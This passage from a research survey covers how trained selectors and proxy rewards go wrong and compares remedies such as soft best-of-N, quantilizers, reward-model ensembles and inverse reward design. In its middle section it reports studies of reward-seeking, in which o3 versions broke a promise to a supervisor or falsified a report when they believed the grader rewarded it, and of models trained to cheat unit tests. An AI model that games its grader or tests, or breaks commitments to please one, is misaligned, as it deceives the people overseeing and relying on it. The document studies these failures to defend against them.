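| w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0 | None | 95% | 95% |
| w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0 | Until 99% correct | 99% | 89% |
| w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0 | Until 99.99% correct | 99.99% | 33% |

A selector that starts out judging correctness keeps most of that ability at first. Further training weakens it because the weight on length grows twice as fast as the weight on correctness. The reward keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Real networks have far more than two features, but they also tend to rely on whichever are easiest to detect. Lee and colleagues call this simplicity bias and note that training several networks separately doesn't remove it, since each has the same bias.

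Training cases like the new one, or counterexamples, would distinguish the two objectives, but reinforcement learning can be slow to learn from them. For the selector that is right in 99% of ordinary cases and 6% of counterexamples, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 for an ordinary case and 0.056 for a counterexample, so one counterexample offsets the effect of about six ordinary cases on the length weight. Counterexamples would have to make up about 15% of the data to stop that weight from growing at this point. The figure is about 30% with GRPO, which gives extra weight to cases the model almost always gets right, and about 1% with supervised cross-entropy training.

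A language model that reasons before choosing can reach the same choice by different kinds of reasoning. Suppose that before training, 30% of its reasoning texts compare the arguments in the answers, 10% compare the answers' lengths, and 60% end in a wrong choice. The first two kinds earn the same reward, but training reinforces the more common one more often. If each kind has its own score and the updates are small, 95% of texts compare arguments and 4% compare lengths by the time the average reward reaches 0.99. If the starting shares of these two kinds were swapped, 95% would compare lengths instead. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

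### Learning several rules and choosing between them

A designer can train a model to learn several rules and then collect evidence to choose between them, rather than leave the choice to chance. DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, does this for supervised classifiers. It trains a single network with several outputs, or heads, each of which learns to predict the training labels. It also runs the heads on unlabelled examples from the new setting and penalises them when one head's prediction gives information about another's.

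DivDis pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence instead of only rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature. It then obtains labels for the examples where the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, the label of one cow in a desert can show which head recognises animals and which recognises backgrounds.

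Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They removed every training picture in which the bird and background didn't match, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would score 50%:

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
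|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two separately trained networks, with labels used to pick one | 36.0% |
| Group DRO, an existing method for uneven groups | 47.1% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Using labels to pick between two ordinary networks helped little, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. Similarly, a selector can't succeed if none of the candidate outputs is good.

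The number of labels needed to pick the best head has an upper limit. Let N be the number of heads and D the difference in error rate between the best and the second best. If the measured error of every head is within D/2 of its true error, the best head wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random samples strays from its true value, says that m random labels put a given head outside this range with probability at most 2exp(−mD²/2). For all N heads together, the probability is at most 2N exp(−mD²/2). Setting this equal to the acceptable probability of failure, d, gives:

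m = 2(log 2N − log d)/D²

For two heads (N = 2), a gap of D = 0.2 and d = 0.05, m = 2(1.386 + 2.996)/0.04, or about 219 labels. The number of heads affects this total much less than the gap does. Twenty heads with the same gap would need about 334 labels, while two heads with a gap of 0.1 would need about 876.

Far fewer labels are often enough, because this limit assumes that the labelled examples are random and allows for the worst case. Suppose two selectors choose differently in 20% of new cases, and the better one is right every time they differ. D is again 0.2, but a single label on one of those cases shows which selector is better, and 14 randomly chosen cases have a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ. If the better selector is right in only three-quarters of the disagreements, nine labels on such cases give a 95% chance of identifying it. In one experiment by Lee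 and colleagues, a single well-chosen label was enough.

Getting a head to learn the intended rule is harder. In a test where each of four side-by-side pictures predicted the label, four heads together learned the handwritten digits almost perfectly (99.4%). On the photographs of objects, the best head scored 53.4%, barely above chance, although 68.7% was achievable. On the chest X-rays, among patients without a drain, the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one rose only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

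DivDis also needs unlabelled examples for which the competing features predict different labels. A developer could apply the same approach to a selector by training two heads on the same rewards and having people check the candidate sets from which the heads select different outputs. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### When the other objective is the reward itself

For a capable language model, another objective that fits the training data is "do what the grader rewards", where the grader is the program or model that scores its outputs. Following this objective gets as much reward as following the intended one when the grader is right, and more when the grader is wrong. Counterexamples can separate correctness from length, but they don't rule out this objective if the same grader scores them.

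In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit. For example, a model that always skips difficult tests may never have reasoned about a grader.

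To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Instead of relying on the prompt, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the preference as fact. The documents never described how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply imitate an example.

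Changing one belief was not enough either. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. Each experiment therefore used two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader prefers f and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies do f:

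gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other authority prefers f

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. It broke the promise this often, in about 300 runs per figure:

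| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap is more informative than the individual rates. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not make it much more willing to break promises, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far less willing. The early version's rate fell well below its starting level under both beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make a model more honest in general. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

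A similar trend appeared for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version followed the grader's preference more often than the early one did, whether the competing preference came from users, leadership or a fictional European law. When two authorities other than the grader disagreed, the gap between them changed little. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

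### How reliable is the measurement?

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known authority. It gave the right result for the model trained to please the grader and the one trained to please the leadership. For the model trained to please users, it wrongly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks, but that model had learned its role least well.

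Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on unit tests, and these provided an independent check. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had also judged that the training affected the OpenAI model more strongly.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a negative result could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the fine-tuning didn't work.

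That makes a later negative result hard to interpret. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect when trying to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The simplest explanation is that the effect depends on the model and its training, but a weakness in the method could also explain the result.

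### Does training make reward the goal?

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning, because tracking the grader earns a high reward under almost any reward function. A habit such as running to the right, by contrast, earns a high reward only in certain environments.

The gradient formula shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose a model trains in K environments, and in each one a local habit and reasoning about the grader both earn full reward, but the habit is 100 times as common at the start. Success in any environment reinforces reasoning about the grader, while each habit is reinforced only in its own environment. Reasoning about the grader therefore becomes more common relative to each habit when K is above 100. If it starts out ten times rarer, K must be above 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a more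 detailed toy model, finds the same kind of trade-off between the starting probability of reward-seeking and the diversity of training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread during training have so far been mostly qualitative, and these measurements would let researchers test them.

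Others hold that reward shapes a model's habits without becoming its goal. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner (2022) for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever produced a successful action. The coin agent fits this view because it learned a habit of moving right and did not need to represent its reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that high reward for a behaviour reinforces whichever motivation led to it. If a model solves a task because it wants to help the user, the reward strengthens that motivation.

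Following the user's intention also works across environments, so the argument from variety does not settle the dispute. Variety weakens narrow habits, but it favours reward-seeking over following the user's intention only if the grader often rewards something unintended, or if reasoning about the grader was already more common. The o3 results are evidence that reward-seeking can grow in a real training run. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, since the definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that tries to satisfy its grader for some other purpose.

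### Would this carry over to selectors?

These language-model experiments all use models that write programs or carry out tasks. The result would apply to a trained selector only if the selector had some representation of its grader. A language model that compares candidates in words could have one, because its training data probably included text about graders and unit tests. A small network that only computes a score for each candidate is more likely to learn direct cues such as length.

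For a selector to learn reward-seeking, training would also have to favour reasoning about the grader over simpler rules. Selectors usually train on one kind of task in one format, so a habit such as choosing the longest answer can work in nearly every case, and reward-seeking has little of the advantage it would have across varied tasks. Reward-seeking is more plausible in a selector built from a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, because that model may already have the tendency.

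Finally, the candidates would have to include one that the grader ranks highest and the user does not. In mathematics with a reliable answer key, a selector whose objective is the grader's approval makes the same choice as one whose objective is the correct answer. In software, their choices could differ whenever an incorrect program passes the tests.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test this directly. One copy of a selector would learn that its grader prefers short programs and users prefer long ones, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Both would then choose among the same correct programs of different lengths. If the selector follows the grader, the first copy would choose short programs and the second would choose long ones.

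## What reduces the risk, and what does it cost?

Some remedies weaken selection, so that an overrated candidate is less likely to be chosen, and others correct the reward. Researchers have tested the first kind on fixed rules such as best-of-N and sometimes on generators, but none of the experiments below used a trained selector.

### Choosing less greedily

The simplest way to weaken selection is to draw fewer candidates. Soft best-of-N, the partly random rule that helped the simulated robot arm, instead keeps all the candidates. If rᵢ is the proxy score of candidate i, its probability is:

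pᵢ = exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

A larger λ favours high scores more strongly. Suppose three candidates have proxy scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, but true values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. The proxy overrates the first one:

| λ | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.37 |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |

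The best λ here is about 3. The improvement is modest because soft best-of-N never makes a lower-scoring candidate more likely than a higher-scoring one. It still selects the overrated candidate more than half the time.

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, generates that many candidates and takes the one with the highest score. They show that its divergence from the generator is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average score rank.

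That efficiency is in raising the proxy reward, so Best-of-Poisson is not a safeguard by itself. In the earlier example, where the proxy ranks candidates perfectly except that the 1% it ranks highest are worthless, Best-of-Poisson reaches a true value of 0.81 with an average of 10 candidates but only 0.36 with an average of 100. Best-of-N gives the same figures.

### Finding the peak

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the setting at which the true reward peaks. It needs a sample of candidates with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and then finds where the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-N, that is the N that solves:

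∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

Q(u) is again the average true value at score rank u, and the left side is the derivative of V(N). In the example with the worthless top 1%, the solution is N = 9.49, which agrees with the peak at 9 and 10.

The method assumes that the true reward has at most one turning point. If it has more, the solution may be a low point or the lower of two peaks. Khalaf and colleagues also found the calculation numerically unstable for soft best-of-N in a simple example.

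A controlled experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking at the top. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-N with the best λ improved the result by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N when there were about 50 or more candidates.

They then tested small reward models, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, as proxies for a larger reward model that supplied the true reward. Each of 800 prompts had 12,600 responses. Where the true reward rose and then fell under best-of-N, well-tuned soft best-of-N reached about the same peak and then stayed nearly level as N grew. Some proxies were misleading from the start, and for those the best setting was to choose a response at random. In other runs the true reward was flat or falling at first and rose only at large N, so a test with few candidates would have missed the rise.

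This approach requires true-reward data. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration and suggest using a stronger model as the judge when human labels are too expensive, but the calibration then includes that judge's errors. The calibration may also need repeating when the generator changes, since a reward model can work well on one generator's programs and badly on another's.

### Limiting how far selection can go

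Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as the generator did, so drawing more candidates also loosens the limit on harm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two. Their pessimistic rule gives each candidate the weight:

wᵢ = max(0, (rᵢ − t)/β)

The designer sets β, and the algorithm chooses the threshold t so that the average weight is 1. It then accepts candidates at random in proportion to their weights. In the three-candidate example, β = 0.5 gives t = 0.2 and weights of 1.6, 1.4 and 0. The average true value is then 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the best soft rule, because these weights exclude the worst candidate and favor the top one only slightly over the second.

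The weights grow linearly with the score, while in soft best-of-N they grow exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and some maximum, the largest possible weight depends on that maximum and β, but not on N. Adding candidates therefore makes the calculation more precise without making selection favor high scores more strongly.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β, the pessimistic rule's shortfall from a good policy is at most proportional to ε, the reward model's typical error on the generator's ordinary outputs. For best-of-N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best N. Dividing ε by eight therefore divides the pessimistic rule's maximum shortfall by eight, but best-of-N's only by four. The pessimistic rule may still get worse as N grows, but it never falls below the guaranteed level.

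The experiments show a smaller difference. Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and scored them with four reward models. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule left it about unchanged (+0.9%). Across three tasks and four reward models, the pessimistic rule had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used its best β for each case but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal.

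A quantilizer is an older rule based on a similar limit. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for cases where the utility function leaves out some of what the operators care about (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks the generator's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With 100 candidates and q = 0.1, it picks one of the ten highest-scoring outputs.

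The limit on harm takes one line to prove. A quantilizer gives each output either zero probability or 1/q times the generator's probability π(y). If c(y) is the harm from output y, and is never negative, then:

expected harm ≤ Σ (1/q) π(y) c(y) = (1/q) × the generator's expected harm

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the generator's, however inaccurate the scores are. Best-of-10 has the same limit, but the quantilizer's choice has a higher average score rank (0.95, compared with 0.91). However, the quantilizer has to generate many more candidates.

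The limit is useful only if the generator seldom causes harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes the required base distribution as one that people could sample from many times without getting a bad output. If 10% of a generator's programs delete files and all of them get the top test scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks such a program every time. *when to use quantilization* similarly assumes that designers may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Another post, *explained simply quantilizers*, warns that correlations between repeated choices can multiply the harm beyond the limit for one choice.

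All of these rules can be compared on the proxy with the worthless top 1%, using the score rank as the score. The last three rows assume a very large number of candidates:

| Rule | Best setting | True value | True value at that setting if the proxy were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 9 or 10 | 0.81 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 10.5 candidates on average | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 10.6 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
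| Pessimistic rule | β = 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The quantilizer does best here because this proxy fails only at the very top of the ranking, and the quantilizer gives those outputs no extra weight. The last column shows what is lost by being cautious. With a perfect proxy, ordinary best-of-100 would reach 0.99.

No setting makes up for a common flaw in the proxy. If the worthless candidates filled the top 10% of the ranking instead of the top 1%, the best quantilizer would reach only 0.56 and the best N only 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a random choice. Finding the best setting also requires knowing how the proxy fails, and learning that again requires true-reward data.

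### Adapting to each request

One setting may be too cautious for some requests and too greedy for others. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) therefore adjust the rule to the scores of each request's candidates. Their rule is close to soft best-of-N when high scores are rare and to the pessimistic rule when many candidates score near the maximum. They call the second case heavy-tailed, in a different sense from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

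With scores between 0 and 1, let r₍₁₎ be the highest score, r₍₂₎ the next, and so on. The method measures how tightly the top K scores crowd towards the maximum:

κ = (1/K) Σᵢ log[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)]

It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, and gives a candidate with score r the weight [1 + (α − 1)r/T]^(1/(α−1)), where T is a temperature. This weight becomes exponential in r as α approaches 1 and is linear in r at α = 2. For example, with K = 2 and κ₀ = 0.5, top scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90 give κ = 1.26 and α = 1.72, so the rule is fairly cautious. Top scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 give κ = 0.21 and α = 1.30.

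In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, best-of-N often improved and then declined as N rose to 1,024, while the pessimistic rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic rule and avoided best-of-N's decline.

Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. They set K to the square root of N, so with 16 candidates κ depends on only the top five scores. A more basic limitation is that κ is calculated only from proxy scores. A group of correct programs and a group of programs that trick the tests get the same κ if their scores are the same, so the method applies the same caution to both.

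### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models, on the theory that a candidate is unlikely to fool them all. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The difference matters when one model makes a large error:

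| | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Candidate B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.66 |

The mean favours A because of a single score, while the other two methods favour B.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and treated a much larger reward model's scores as the true reward. They tested best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates. With accurate training labels, all three methods of combining the five models' scores avoided the decline in true reward and ended about 30% above the average single reward model. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the gain was about 75%, but averaging the scores still led to a decline at large N. The other two methods avoided it.

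They also trained a generator by reinforcement learning on the combined scores. The two cautious methods reduced the decline in true reward, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Five reward models take more compute to train and run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute, a single network with three outputs that each give a score. It did about as well as three separate models when used to train a generator by reinforcement learning.

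Ensembles cannot remove errors that their members share. Suppose each model's error has an independent part with variance 1 and a shared part with variance 1. The mean of k models then has an error variance of 1 + 1/k. Five models reduce it from 2 to 1.2, but no number of models reduces it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the policy it produces approaches the best one for the members' average reward, which is the intended policy only if the members have no shared bias.

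Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that the reward models in an ensemble shared errors. Every reward model trained to score helpfulness overrated certain formulaic answers, and the generator learned to overuse them. Models rewarded for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short. Ensembles were more robust when their members had been pretrained separately from different random seeds, but pretraining is the most expensive part of building a model. Taking the lowest score did worse overall than the other methods in this study, so the good results Coste and colleagues got with that method may not carry over to other settings.

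### Can a reward be safe to optimise?

If a higher proxy reward never meant a lower true reward, there would be no need to weaken selection. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is not hackable, although it leaves out the kitchen.

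This second reward is safe only because the robot's policies are fixed lists of rooms. If policies may also choose at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Even ranking every candidate correctly isn't enough:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Always choose 2 | Choose 1 or 3 at random |
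|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| True value | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. Ruling this out requires differences in proxy score to be proportional to differences in true value. A trained selector with softmax probabilities can represent almost any such mixture, so the result applies to it.

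Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any such pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from the better one to the worse one. In the table, training on the proxy would eventually lead to candidate 1, the right choice. The result therefore does not show that every imperfect proxy causes harm, only that a designer can rarely rule out harm by inspecting the reward alone.

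### Constraints, penalties and better labels

A designer can remove particular faults from the reward. When a score is the sum of progress and safety terms, enough progress can outweigh a predicted violation. A hard constraint prevents this by discarding every candidate with a predicted violation before selection. With a trained selector, the system can set those candidates' probabilities to zero, so the selector cannot pick them, whatever it has learned.

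The system then needs a fallback, such as stopping or asking for help, for cases where no candidate passes. The robot study had such cases when there were only five candidates to choose from.

A constraint also does nothing about violations that the verifier misses. Suppose 20% of candidates are unsafe and the verifier misses 5% of those, so 1% of all candidates are unsafe but pass. If unsafe shortcuts make the fastest progress, best-of-75 chooses one whenever at least one of the 75 candidates is unsafe but passes, which happens 53% of the time.

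Where some risk is acceptable, the penalty for an error should match the harm it does. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct program, −c for a wrong one, and 0 for returning nothing. The selector should then choose a program that is correct with probability p only if p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c). If c is 4, it should choose only when it is more than 80% confident. With no penalty, it should always choose something.

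Matched penalties require someone to estimate how serious each error is, and the training algorithm has to preserve the penalties, which GRPO may not do. They also work only if the reward detects the error. For example, a penalty for wrong programs has no effect on a wrong program that passes every test. A penalty also can't reveal what an ambiguous request means, so the system may have to ask the user.

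Labelling the candidates that the selector ranks highest addresses undetected errors more directly. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, and the models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best. Testing on ordinary data therefore reveals little about how accurately a reward model scores the candidates that selection picks.

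Labeling randomly chosen candidates is an inefficient way to check the highest-scoring ones. Among 1,000 random candidates, only about ten fall in the top 1% by score. If 30% of the top 1% are bad, an estimate of that share from ten labels has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Labeling 1,000 candidates from the top 1% instead reduces the standard error to 1.4 points. The system has to generate and score about 100,000 candidates to find them, but people still label only 1,000.

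Designers can label a trained selector's choices, add them to the training data and train again. The new selector may prefer different candidates, so they have to repeat the process. They should also keep some random candidates in the data, or the selector may get worse at ordinary comparisons. This argument follows from the statistics and the disagreements that Eisenstein and colleagues measured, but their study did not test the remedy.

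### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remedies so far assume that someone has noticed the problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, concerns situations the designer did not foresee. It treats the written reward as evidence about the intended objective rather than as the objective itself. The assumption, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states plainly, is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. By Bayes' rule:

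P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose a designer rewards programs for passing tests, and no program deletes a file during training. The reward would work equally well in training whether or not the designer minds deletions, so it gives no evidence about that preference. If some programs had deleted files during training and the designer had still left out a penalty, that would be evidence that the designer doesn't mind deletions.

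The system then uses this uncertainty to avoid risky choices. Let program A pass the tests and delete files, and let program B pass but run more slowly. Give a 1% probability to the possibility that deletion costs 10:

| | Value if deletion is harmless (99%) | Value if deletion costs 10 (1%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | −9 | 0.9 | −9 |
| Program B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

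Maximising the average favours A, and maximising the worst case favours B. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions of the second, more cautious rule, including taking the worst case for each state, taking it for a whole sequence of actions, and comparing with a known baseline.

The method needs a list of possible objectives that includes the right one. If nobody thought file deletion might matter, no objective on the list will account for it. But if the list is long, almost any unfamiliar candidate is bad under some objective, so a strict worst-case rule would reject useful new solutions.

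The inference can also go wrong if the system is wrong about which options the designer considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested a related case with simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal square, and the best of these crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so it badly misjudged what the person wanted. In randomised tests, wrong assumptions about the options usually did not change the robot's behaviour, but in a few cases the loss was large. The equivalent mistake with a written reward would be to assume that the designer had considered file deletion and chosen not to penalise it.

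### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Failure it addresses | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson with HedgeTune | True rewards for a sample of candidates | Overrated candidates at the top of the ranking | Some of the gain where the proxy is right |
| Pessimistic rule | A well-chosen β and many candidates | Decline as N grows | Rare excellent candidates |
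| Best-of-Tails | At least 50 or so candidates | One setting that doesn't suit every request | Simplicity, since it has more settings to tune |
| Quantilizer | A generator that seldom causes harm | Rare harms that the score ignores | The advantage of the very best candidates |
| Ensemble | Several reward models with different errors | Errors that only some members make | Computing time, and good candidates on which members disagree |
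| Hard constraint | A reliable detector and a fallback | Violations that progress outweighs | Some requests get no answer |
| Matched penalties | Estimates of real costs | Wrong weights in the reward | Retraining when the costs change |
| Labels on top-ranked candidates | Repeated labelling | Errors that ordinary test data miss | Labelling time |
| Inverse reward design | A list of possible objectives | Considerations missing from the reward | Useful but unfamiliar candidates |

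The experiments on soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson, the pessimistic rule and Best-of-Tails all used fixed rules to select outputs. Ensembles have also worked in reinforcement learning, but for training generators rather than selectors. The evidence for quantilizers is a proof, and *Inverse Reward Design* studied robots that plan their actions. We can therefore only infer how well any of these methods would work on a trained selector.

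Making the choice more random would probably help a trained selector less than it helps best-of-N. If the selector has learned to prefer polished but wrong answers, more randomness can only move it towards a random pick. In the earlier example with two candidates, this would raise its accuracy from 25% to at most 50%.

An ensemble of reward models would mainly help by diluting the biases of individual members, such as a bias toward long answers, since training already averages out random errors. A bias that every member shares would remain in the reward, and the selector would learn it. Labels on the selector's own choices could correct a shared bias, provided that the people or programs supplying the labels don't have it too.
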